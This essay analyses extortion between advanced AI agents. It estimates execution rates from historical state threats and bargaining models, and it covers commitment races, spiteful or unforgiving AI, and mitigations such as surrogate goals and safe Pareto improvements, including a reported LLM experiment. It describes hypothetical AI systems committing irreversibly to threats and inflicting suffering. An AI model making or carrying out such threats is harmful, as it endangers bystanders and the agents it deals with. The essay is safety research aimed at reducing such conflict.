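History offers some evidence about human threats, but the usual figures measure how often threats work. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it didn't. These are called compellent threats, as opposed to deterrent threats, which are meant to stop another state from acting. The target complied fully in 87 cases, or 41.4 percent.

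The other 58.6 percent includes targets that complied in part and threateners that backed down, as well as threats that were carried out, so it is not an execution rate. Some of the successes may also have involved force, since a target can comply after an attack has begun. The failure rate is therefore only a rough guide to how high the execution rate could be.

Nuclear powers show how much the rate at which threats fail can differ from the rate at which they are carried out. In Sechser's data, 27 of the 33 threats that nuclear states made against non-nuclear ones failed, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many of the 33 were probably threats of conventional force only. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) finds a success rate of 30 percent for nuclear compellence, compared with 18 percent in Sechser's data. Sechser's sample is so small that four more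 successes would have closed the gap.

Some threats that states carried out weren't executed threats in the sense used here. Sechser deliberately keeps potentially insincere threats in his data, including any that a state made hoping for a refusal that would justify a war. His example, from before the period his data cover, is Austria's 1914 ultimatum to Serbia, which Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would reject. A less clear case comes from Jakobsen's *Coercive Diplomacy* (2007). In 2001, the United States threatened to attack the Taliban unless they handed over Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders and closed the training camps. The Taliban refused, and the air strikes followed. But the United States already had a strong reason to destroy the camps, so at least part of the harm might have happened without any ultimatum.

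Sechser's data also allow a rough check of the uniform model, in which threateners who lose less by carrying out a threat make larger demands and are refused more often. States with higher military spending than their targets, which would probably lose less by carrying out their threats, got full compliance in 36 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for the rest. This fits the model, but Sechser suggests instead that giving in to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation. The comparison doesn't control for anything else, so either explanation could be right. Costly signals seem to help. Threats accompanied by troop movements or similar displays succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for threats without them.

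Kidnapping and ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment) are closer in some ways to extortion between advanced agents. The criminals mostly want money and would gain little from the harm itself. They also make many similar threats, so they have a reputation to protect. But kidnappers and ransomware gangs should carry out their threats at quite different rates. A kidnapper who kills a hostage gives up the only thing he has to trade and faces a much harsher punishment, while a ransomware gang loses almost nothing by publishing a company's files. An average across human extortion would hide this difference, and the estimate for AI systems depends heavily on which crime their threats would resemble.

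### Which threats enter the record

States choose when to make threats, so recorded threats aren't a random sample of those they could have made. According to *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, leaders often pass up chances to use their nuclear arsenals as leverage, even when this might mean political defeat. If they hold back because they expect to fail, threats in general would work even less often than the recorded ones. But their reason may instead be that they find such threats repugnant, in which case an AI system without that reluctance might make many more.

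Successful threats may also leave fewer traces than executed ones. Some work without being stated, and a government that gives in may prefer to keep quiet about it. Suppose that out of 100 threats, 70 succeed, and the threatener drops 20 and carries out 10. If historians find every executed threat, half of the dropped ones and 30 percent of the successes, they will list 41 threats, 10 of them executed. The execution rate will appear to be 24 percent when it is actually 10 percent. Companies that quietly pay ransoms would distort cybercrime figures in the same way.

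A few aggressive states also account for much of Sechser's data. Some threats came from several states, so he counts pairs of threatener and target, of which there are 242. Japan was the threatener in 28 pairs and China the target in 24, mostly in the 1930s. Without Japan's campaign against China, the averages might be quite different. A future with only a handful of powerful agents would depend even more on what each agent was like.

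Even with perfect records, researchers couldn't predict which disputes would end in violence. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. This matters less for estimating expected suffering, which requires a rate rather than a prediction for each case, but the rate has to come from agents in similar circumstances.

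### From states to AI systems

Advanced AI systems could differ from states in ways that push the execution rate in opposite directions. States often back down after a refusal, while an AI system might irreversibly commit to carrying out its threat. Suppose targets refuse half of all threats from states, and states carry out a fifth of the refused threats, for an execution rate of 10 percent. If AI systems always carry out refused threats, but targets therefore refuse only 10 percent of them, the rate is still 10 percent. It would be lower if fewer targets refused, and higher if targets didn't believe the commitments.

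How much a threatener loses by carrying out a threat could also change. A war kills a state's own people and may bring down its leaders, but an AI system acting from a star system that nobody can conquer might lose only some energy and raw materials. In the uniform model, smaller losses lead to larger demands and more threats carried out. Better information counteracts this effect, and once the threatener in the model knows enough about its targets, it carries out no threats, regardless of how much it would lose by doing so.

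Defensible estimates of the share of threats carried out because of misjudgement alone range from a small fraction of 1 percent to about 30 percent. The high estimates fit a threatener that loses almost nothing by carrying out its threats and knows its targets' losses only to within a factor of about three, while the low ones fit agents that can usually verify what they learn about each other. Human history doesn't narrow the range much, because states have never been able to inspect each other's intentions directly.

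## Threats carried out because commitments clash

Even if two agents know everything about each other's strength and potential losses from conflict, they can still carry out threats if each commits to a demand before learning what the other has committed to.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather lose than crash. If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, she can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash, even if each knows exactly how fast the other is going and how much the other wants to live.

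In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling first explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up some of her freedom to choose. In extortion too, whichever side commits first gets its way if the other side knows about the commitment. But if both sides commit without knowing of the other's commitment, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

### A game with two demands

Suppose that two AI systems have to divide a prize worth 1, and each commits in secret to demanding either 0.6 or 0.4. If both demand 0.4, they split the prize evenly. If both demand 0.6, they carry out the threats behind their demands, and each loses L. These are the payoffs to one of the agents:

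| | Other demands 0.6 | Other demands 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 0.6** | −L | 0.6 |
| **Demand 0.4** | 0.4 | 0.5 |

An agent does best by demanding 0.6 if the other demands 0.4, and 0.4 if the other demands 0.6. They would never clash if both knew which of them was going to get the larger share. If nothing settles that, the usual prediction is the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random and neither could gain by changing its odds. When the other agent demands 0.6 with probability p, both demands pay equally well if

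(1 − p) × 0.6 − p × L = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 0.4

which gives

p = 0.1 / (0.5 + L)

| Loss from a clash (L) | Chance that each demands 0.6 | Chance of a clash | Expected loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.005 |
| 9.5 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001 |

The last column compares each agent's average payoff with the 0.5 it would get from an even split. When L is 0.5, a clash leaves each agent 1 unit worse off than an even split and happens 1 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.01. When L is 9.5, a clash is ten times as bad but a hundredth as likely. More destructive threats therefore reduce the expected loss to the two agents, which is the familiar argument for nuclear deterrence.

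But L includes only harms that the agents care about. Suppose that a clash with L at 0.5 also causes 9 units of suffering to beings that neither agent cares about. The chance of a clash is 1 percent, so the expected suffering is 0.09. If both agents minded this suffering as much as their own losses, L would be 9.5 and the expected suffering would be 0.0009. Agents who didn't care about the suffering would clash just as often if it were 9 million units instead of 9.

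The outcome is less clear if only one agent cares. Suppose an altruistic agent would lose 9.5 in a clash and its rival would lose 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, the altruist demands 0.6 ten times as often as its rival, because each agent's probability of demanding 0.6 depends on what the other would lose. This prediction seems backwards. More plausibly, the rival would always demand 0.6, knowing how much the altruist would hate a clash, and the altruist would accept 0.4. The danger is that the altruist expects this and commits in advance to refusing 0.4.

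When 1 percent of encounters end in a clash, the execution rate depends on which demands count as threats. If only demands for 0.6 count, each has a 10 percent chance of meeting another, so the execution rate is 10 percent. It is 1 percent only if demands for 0.4 count too.

### When agents are wrong about each other

The mixed equilibrium assumes that each agent knows exactly how likely the other is to demand 0.6. When L is 0.5, an agent should demand 0.6 if it thinks that chance is below 10 percent. If both agents think it is 5 percent, both demand 0.6, so they clash.

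Suppose that 30 percent of agents underestimate the chance in this way and the rest overestimate it. Two agents who meet at random will clash 9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Raising L to 9.5 lowers the cutoff to 1 percent, but if 30 percent of agents still put the chance below the cutoff, two agents who meet at random will still clash 9 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent in equilibrium. Higher stakes protect the agents only if they can tell a chance of half a percent from one of 2 percent, perhaps when facing a rival unlike any they have met before.

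Mistakes can also prevent clashes, since agents who all overestimate the danger will demand 0.4. But the equilibrium rate is so low that mistakes can raise it much more than they can lower it. An estimator who is 95 percent sure of the 0.01 percent rate, and otherwise expects 9 percent, should use the average of about 0.46 percent, nearly all of which comes from the case where agents make mistakes.

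### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a reason why an agent would commit before learning what its rival has done. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in and wouldn't retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation. Each agent can therefore gain by committing before the others, so they all want to commit as early as possible, when they know the least.

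Whether one agent commits "before" another depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. If one agent commits on Monday and its rival commits on Friday without having heard of that commitment, the first agent has gained nothing by being early.

An agent could also make a huge number of commitments at once by becoming "updateless", which roughly means following whatever policy looked best before it learned about its situation. Kokotajlo thinks agents would have strong incentives to do this early. But no real agent can work out all the consequences of such a policy, so it would have to decide how long to think before committing. If other agents could predict its thoughts and were already reacting to them, it would be under pressure to stop thinking soon.

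In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs each decide to punish bullies heavily but have different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks bullying is demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Many years later the AGIs meet and end up in all-out war.

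Reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of energy. A values every unit equally, while B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total. If their commitments were reversed, they would demand only about 83 and there would be no conflict. Agents who tend to adopt whichever standard favours them will clash more often than agents who choose one at random.

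Kokotajlo argues that even agents this capable could fail to see the disaster coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to see it. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This would have gone badly if she had been able to make binding commitments. He is not reassured that costly fights are rare among people, because AI systems could bind themselves much more easily.

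Kokotajlo's argument gives a convincing reason to commit early, but little indication of how strong that reason is. Committing early helps only if other agents give in to commitments they learn about. If most agents are known to ignore commitments made to exploit them, an agent gains little by committing first. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

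### Commitments that might fail

Real commitments sometimes fail, and in some economic models this makes clashes harder to avoid. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes the first such model, which Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Two negotiators announce their demands, and each then privately learns how much it would cost to back down. With probability q, the cost is more than the whole prize, and otherwise it is zero. If the demands are incompatible and both costs are high, neither negotiator backs down and both get nothing.

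Dutta's version of the model always has an equilibrium in which the negotiators have a q² chance of failing to agree. If q is less than one half, every equilibrium has some chance of failure. A greedy demand is tempting when q is low because the other side's penalty for backing down is probably small enough for it to give in, and a negotiator whose own penalty turns out to be zero loses nothing by backing down. The same results hold when both negotiators learn both penalties before deciding whether to back down, so clashes in this model don't depend on private information.

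In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, which Dutta also describes, each commitment holds with a fixed probability, and both sides end up demanding the whole prize. If your rival demands everything and its commitment holds, you get nothing whether or not you make a demand, so you may as well demand everything too in case its commitment fails. If each commitment holds 90 percent of the time, both hold 81 percent of the time. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, such clashes may be unavoidable if the two sides can attempt commitments only before the negotiations and can't be certain the commitments will hold.

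But this rate can't be used directly for threats, because failing to agree in the model leaves both sides with nothing, while an executed threat usually leaves them with less than that. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a clash leaves each side with −1, and they split the prize evenly if neither commitment holds. Answering a demand for everything with the same demand is then worthwhile only if commitments hold less than a third of the time.

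The results also change if the cost of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the whole prize, and both sides observe the costs almost exactly. A greedier demand then strengthens the other side's commitment. Suppose A demands 0.8, B demands 0.6, and backing down costs either of them 0.3. If B gives in, it gets 0.2 minus 0.3, a net loss of 0.1, so it prefers to hold out and get nothing. If A gives in, it gets 0.4 minus 0.3, a net gain of 0.1, so it prefers to back down. Because the greedier agent has to back down, neither wants to be the greedier one. Dutta shows that under these assumptions, negotiators who face the same cost never fail to agree. His later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, also predicts immediate agreement between bargainers who know each other well.

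A politician who backs down may lose some votes, which fits the model where the penalty for backing down is intermediate. An AI system that has deleted its ability to back down is closer to the models where clashes are common. But if its commitments are certain to hold, the two-demand game fits better, because the system isn't gambling on whether they will hold.

Adding parties can make the problem worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that there is always an inefficient equilibrium when everyone has to approve a deal, but that every equilibrium is efficient when a majority is enough. Powerful agents who can each wreck a settlement are effectively bargaining under the unanimity rule.

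People clash less than these theories predict. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other set the smallest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit in advance, theory predicted that they would demand 10 euros, but they asked for about half. When both players could commit at the same time, both usually chose about half, and in the late rounds they lost almost no money by failing to agree.

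AI systems that want completely different things may have no compromise as obvious as an even split is for two people dividing cash. The experiment also involved only small stakes. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to. For clashes alone, a range of 0.01 to 10 percent of encounters seems defensible, with the higher figures applying to agents that commit early and know little about each other's commitments.

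### Could agents avoid a clash?

Agents could make their commitments conditional. An agent might demand 0.6 but promise to back down if it finds that the other has also demanded 0.6. If both do this, both back down and split the prize evenly. But if only one includes the condition, it gets 0.4 and the other gets 0.6. If neither includes it, they clash. These payoffs are the same as in the original game, with the conditional demand replacing the low one, so the chance of a clash is also the same.

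It is better to cooperate only with agents that have committed to the same strategy, since this concedes nothing to a rival that makes unconditional demands. But verifying a commitment takes time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

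Suppose each system commits at a random moment during one year, unless it has already verified the other's commitment. If verification takes ten days, the chance of a clash is about 5 percent, and if it takes an hour, about 0.02 percent. Verification between star systems would take years at least. Two powers 100 light years apart that each commit at a random moment in a thousand years would clash 19 percent of the time. A race to commit would make clashes more likely by concentrating the commitments near the start.

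Agents could also agree on a fallback, a kind of arrangement that DiGiovanni calls a safe Pareto improvement. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they accept an outcome less destructive than war, such as the result of a simulated war. In the two-demand game, each agent might get 0.4 after a clash, with the remaining 0.2 wasted. Neither would then be worse off than if it had given in.

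The objection is that a fallback encourages greedy demands. If it always works, demanding 0.6 never yields less than demanding 0.4 and sometimes yields more, so both agents demand 0.6 every time. That wastes some of the prize but harms nobody else. If the fallback instead fails in one clash out of 20, and L is 0.5, each agent demands 0.6 with a probability of 69 percent, so they clash 48 percent of the time. About 2.4 percent of encounters then end in executed threats, compared with 1 percent without a fallback.

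If the agents' demands stayed the same, this fallback would instead reduce executed threats to 0.05 percent of encounters. Agents could therefore refuse a fallback to any rival that makes higher demands because of it. But this is hard to check, because it requires knowing what the rival would have demanded in a situation that never arose. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 percent whether or not its rival accepts the fallback, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. Agents might also insist on different fallbacks and clash over those.

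*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed another solution, arguing that a superintelligent system could resist the influence of others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now thinks only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

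The simplest remedy is to wait, since agents who learn about each other before committing can choose compatible demands. But an agent that waits while its rival commits to 0.6 gets only 0.4. Everyone would benefit if all waited, but each could do better by committing just before the rest. An agreement to wait would also require proof that nobody had secretly committed already.

Commitments that expire might be easier to accept. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators who start with incompatible commitments and agree once one commitment lapses. Whether this prevents a threat from being carried out depends on the deadline. If each of two commitments has a 10 percent chance of lapsing each month, the chance that both still hold is 53 percent after three months but only 8 percent after a year. A threatener that expects this has a reason to set a short deadline.

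DiGiovanni worries that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will hastily make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that it has begun testing whether current models would make such commitments. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how well such results would apply to future systems.

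### Spite and unforgivingness

Some agents might carry out a threat because they want to punish whoever refused. Such a preference works like a commitment, although the agent may never have chosen it. In Clifton's illustrative payoffs, the threatener loses 2 units if it carries out the threat, and the target loses 10. The threatener would still carry it out if it valued each unit of the target's loss at more than a fifth of a unit of its own payoff.

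In the two-demand game, let s be the value that each agent places on a unit of the other's loss, compared with a unit of its own gain. The chance that each agent demands 0.6 becomes

p = 0.1 × (1 + s) / ((1 − s) × (0.5 + L))

until it reaches 1. When L is 0.5, raising s from zero to 0.2 increases clashes from 1 percent to 2.25 percent of encounters. At s = 0.5 the figure is 9 percent, and above about 0.82 the agents always clash. If they care only about doing better than each other, s is 1 and no value of L will deter them, because equal losses cancel out.

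Clifton and colleagues suggest that training that rewards systems for beating their opponents could produce spite. In the extreme case, a system's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, which corresponds to s = 1. But a system can learn to win a zero-sum game without learning to want other agents to suffer outside the game. Rewards for solving a problem or helping a user don't depend on a rival losing, so they give less reason to expect spite.

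Language models might also learn from human writing to punish unfair treatment. People often give up money to do this. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, when nobody could commit in advance, responders frequently rejected small offers, even though this left them with nothing. A model that learns this behaviour might still not act on it when the stakes are high. The Center on Long-Term Risk has been studying how personality traits learned in training carry over to other situations, and in 2026 it decided to focus on malevolent traits.

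An unforgiving agent may have no wish to hurt anyone until it believes that someone has wronged it, but then it never stops punishing them. Suppose such an agent deals with a peaceful rival 1,000 times and has a 0.1 percent chance each time of mistaking a harmless act for a broken agreement. It has a 63 percent chance of starting a permanent conflict. If it punished each supposed offence only once, it would wrongly punish the rival once on average over the 1,000 dealings.

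Developers or governments might deliberately make a system unforgiving to deter attacks. This works only if rivals know about it and agree with the system about what counts as an attack. An agent that chooses its own commitments can demand less when a clash would be more destructive, but a system trained to punish every offence may do so regardless of the stakes.

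## How much is spent on carrying out threats and how much suffering results

The suffering from executed threats depends on the fraction of all available resources that agents spend on carrying out threats (the resource share) and on how much suffering each unit of those resources produces. These factors aren't independent, because a threatener that can cause more suffering with each unit can frighten a target with fewer units.

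### What limits the resource share

A threat has to be large enough to make its target yield. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses a model in which the target would lose R by yielding and believes the threat will be carried out with probability P. The target yields only if the threatened loss T is larger than R / P.

The resources needed to threaten that much harm depend on the badness weight, w, which is the ratio of the harm a resource does in its worst use to the good it does in its best use. Suppose a threatener demands 1 percent of all resources from an altruistic agent that would have put them to the best use. If the agent refuses, the threatener will put some of its own resources to the worst use, by the agent's standards. The table shows the smallest share of all resources that the threatener has to commit.

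| Chance of execution, as the target sees it | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 | Harm, relative to the value of the best possible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 100% |

The harm in the last column is the same for every value of w because a threatener that commits only the resources it needs does equal damage by the target's standards, however painful its methods are. An estimator who doubles w should therefore consider halving the resource share.

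The harm from carrying out a threat depends on the threatener's credibility. A threatener that almost nobody believes has to threaten far more harm than one that everybody believes, and its target will probably still refuse if the threat is even slightly too small. If the threatener then carries out the threat, perhaps because of a commitment the target didn't know about, the damage could be enormous.

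A threatener can't spend more on carrying out a threat than it controls, and it has no reason to commit so much that its expected loss from refusals exceeds its expected gain. If it demands 1 percent of all resources, it should commit at most 1 percent when the target has a 50 percent chance of yielding, and at most 9 percent when the chance is 90 percent. In the second case it would carry out one threat in ten on average, so it would spend 0.9 percent of all resources per threat made.

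A threatener that judges its chances correctly and wants only what it demands generally spends less per threat made, on average, than it demands. This limits the product of the execution rate and the resources spent per executed threat. If agents make two such threats, each demanding 1 percent of all resources, the expected share of resources spent on carrying them out is below 2 percent. A threatener could exceed this limit if it is overconfident, hopes to frighten future targets, or enjoys the harm.

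The time spent carrying out the threat could matter even more. Suppose a threatener controls 2 percent of all resources, which would produce a steady output for 10 billion years, and uses all of that output to carry out a threat. If there is a 50 percent chance each century that the target gives in, an outsider intervenes or the commitment lapses, carrying out the threat will last about two centuries on average and use only 0.00000004 percent of all resources. If nothing can ever stop it, it will use the full 2 percent, 50 million times as much.

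A threatener that can stop carrying out its threat would normally do so once it had no hope of a concession, because continuing would waste resources. But a target that expects the harm to end soon has less reason to yield. The threatener therefore has a reason to make the harm hard to stop, for instance by leaving it to an automated system in a star system that nobody can conquer. Whether agents can and would make such arrangements could affect the estimate of expected suffering more than any plausible disagreement about the number of powerful agents.

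### The 1 percent illustration

In their essay on trade and threats, part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that executed threats take up 1 percent of all resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, even worst-case threats reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, its value is certainly negative.

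To reconstruct the calculation, let a future in which all resources go to their best use be worth 100 units. If carrying out threats takes 1 percent of the resources, the other 99 percent produces 99 units of value. If bads and goods have equal weight, the threats subtract 1 unit, leaving 98. One of the two lost units is the harm, and the other is the good that the same resources would have done. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the threats subtract 100 units, and the total is −1.

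With s for the resource share and the best future now worth 1, the value of the future is

V = (1 − s) − w × s = 1 − (1 + w) × s

The future is worth exactly nothing when

s = 1 / (1 + w)

| Badness weight (w) | Break-even resource share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The illustration assumes the 1 percent rather than estimating it, and treats it as certain. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that threats take 1 percent of all resources, and a 90 percent chance that they take nothing, the expected share is 0.1 percent, and the expected value of the future reaches zero only when w is 999. When w is 100, the expected value is still about 90 percent of the maximum. The invented values in the five-factor chain example gave an expected share of 0.02 percent, for which the break-even value of w is 4,999.

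Moorhouse and MacAskill write that even small risks of executed threats "can easily eat into" the expected value of a future in which groups bargain. Whether a small risk destroys most of that value depends heavily on w. If w is 10, a 10 percent chance of losing 1 percent of all resources to threats lowers that expected value by 1.1 percentage points.

But the calculation also assumes that all the other resources go to their best use, and this makes threats look less important than they may be. Forethought reports that MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. If resources not used for threats produce only a fraction g of the value they could, the break-even share becomes

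s = g / (g + w)

With g at 10 percent and w at 10, this is 0.99 percent, almost the same as in the original illustration with a weight of 100. If 1 percent of resources were certain to be spent on worst-case threats, that would cancel all the good in the future. The comparison is only rough, because MacAskill's 5 to 10 percent is an average that may already allow for some very bad futures.

There is some reason to expect that resources spent on threats will come closer to their worst possible use than other resources come to their best. Forethought argues that the best futures are a narrow target, which most people may not aim for or even agree on. The worst uses may be an equally narrow target, but a threatener has an incentive to search for them, because it can commit fewer resources if the threatened agent hates the harm more.

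### How large is the badness weight?

The badness weight combines a fact about how much suffering and happiness resources can produce with a moral judgement about how to compare them. If the worst use produces k times as much suffering per unit of resource as the best use produces happiness, and each unit of suffering counts as much as m units of happiness, then

w = k × m

The five-factor chain includes the amount of suffering per unit of resource, but not m. Someone who changes her mind about m should change her view of whether the future is good overall, but not her estimate of expected suffering.

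MacAskill estimates in draft work that, given moral uncertainty, suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. If the same resources can produce equal amounts of suffering and happiness, w is also between 4 and 10, so carrying out threats would have to use 9 to 20 percent of all resources to cancel an otherwise ideal future. If they can produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, w is between 40 and 100, and the share falls to between 1 and 2.4 percent.

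Human experience suggests that suffering might take fewer resources to produce than happiness. Few people would accept an hour of the worst torture in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure. Evolution could explain this, since a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single meal or mating adds comparatively little. Many moral views also hold that a good life requires several things, such as pleasure, knowledge, freedom and friendship, while severe pain alone can ruin a life.

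The evolutionary argument gives little evidence about minds that someone designs from scratch. An engineer who could make a digital mind suffer intensely might be able to make another equally happy with the same hardware, even if animals cannot feel pleasure that strong. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that simple pleasure and equally intense pain take the same resources to produce in digital minds. But nobody has built a digital mind known to feel either, so it would not be surprising if one took ten times the resources of the other.

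Moral views differ by much more than a factor of ten. On views that give intense suffering absolute priority, m is infinite and the break-even share is zero. On other views, w isn't constant, because the value of good things has an upper limit. For example, a view might count each star system full of suffering as −1 and each star system full of happiness as +1, but only up to a total of +1,000 for happiness. In a future with a billion star systems, threats that use 10,000 of them take up only 0.001 percent of resources, but the future is worth −9,000 on this view.

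Such a view counts good and bad things separately, and the bad total has no limit. If the bad total had a limit as large as the good total's, a future that reached both would be worth zero. Forethought concludes that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to executed threats. This conclusion depends on threats taking a meaningful share of resources, and it doesn't mean that threats are likely.

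The kind of threat also affects how much suffering results per unit of resources spent. Alice could threaten to destroy something good that Bob values, or to withhold help. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives her more leverage for the same resources. If so, threateners who care only about winning would often threaten to cause suffering when their target is an altruist. A target that cares mainly about art or territory would attract different threats, which might cause little suffering.

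### Surrogate goals

An agent can't easily control how many resources a threatener uses, but with a surrogate goal it may be able to steer the threatener towards a harmless target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term in a blog post in 2017.

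*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent negotiates for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

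In the five-factor chain, a perfect surrogate goal would reduce the suffering per unit of resource to zero and leave the number of threats, the execution rate and the resource share unchanged. It wouldn't protect Bob from losing his place in the market.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them more attractive, the agent will lose more to extortion. If it makes them less attractive, a threatener may punish agents for adopting it. That punishment would have to target the original goal, because an agent deciding whether to adopt a surrogate goal doesn't care about the surrogate yet. Adopting a surrogate goal might be a safe first step before tougher policies, such as refusing every threat, because punishment for those policies would then target the surrogate.

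The surrogate goal must also be separate from what the agent already cares about. An agent that wants to survive shouldn't adopt "prevent murder" as its surrogate, because a death threat would target both goals. Even if the goals are separate, a threatener might threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore suggests that the surrogate goal be to prevent a harm that can grow without limit. In his platinum-sphere example, the agent could dislike larger spheres more, so that a threatener who wanted to raise the stakes would plan a bigger sphere.

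Baumann also considers a surrogate goal of preventing something that would actually be wonderful, so that carrying out a threat would improve the world. But the agent would have to pursue that outcome in ordinary life and treat it as bad only when someone threatens to bring it about, so a small error could make the agent work against its own values. He calls this variant particularly brittle.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers to estimate how often the model gave in. They wanted the model to give in to the threat to burn money as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

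Just telling a model about the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it on examples or using a three-step procedure. The first prompt in the procedure asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, the second translates that threat into the ordinary one, and the third asks for a response to the translation. Because the third prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour, which the researchers checked partly with 1,216 scenarios about burning money that involved no threat.

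The experiment shows that a developer can make a model respond to harmless threats roughly as it responds to harmful ones. But the researchers had to write special instructions to get varied behaviour, because some models refused almost every threat while others gave in even to pointless ones. They did the training in April 2024 with GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's. They also didn't test whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real and target it instead.

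### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. The usual method is to create a new game with the same strategic structure but better outcomes. If the players treat equivalent games alike, each outcome of the new game should be as likely as its counterpart in the original.

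Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. The players choose between "dare" and "swerve" by writing down tokens, and have committed in advance to acting on the result. The second player also has an option to concede, which is too bad for her to choose freely but produces the highest total payoff. The players can use that option and share the proceeds. The payoffs for the first and second player are:

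| Tokens chosen | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. Halving all the payoffs and adding the same amount to each doesn't affect which choice is better, so in both games, players who choose at random in equilibrium dare one time in 6 and clash one time in 36. The earlier finding that a milder clash encourages greedier demands doesn't apply here, because the differences between all the payoffs shrink by the same proportion.

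When both tokens are "dare", the players crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise swerve together, which gives each of them −2 on average. If the crash would also have harmed bystanders, their expected suffering per clash falls by 58 percent. But by definition, a safe Pareto improvement only has to benefit the players, so it isn't guaranteed to help bystanders.

Another of their schemes would eliminate the crash. The players promise to take the action with the highest total payoff whatever the tokens show. If both tokens show "dare", the players pay a large sum to an outsider, so that each ends up as badly off as after a crash. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance, and the players share the price. In their version of Chicken, the payment is 24 units. An outsider who expects both tokens to show "dare" 1 time in 36 should be willing to pay up to two thirds of a unit for that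 right.

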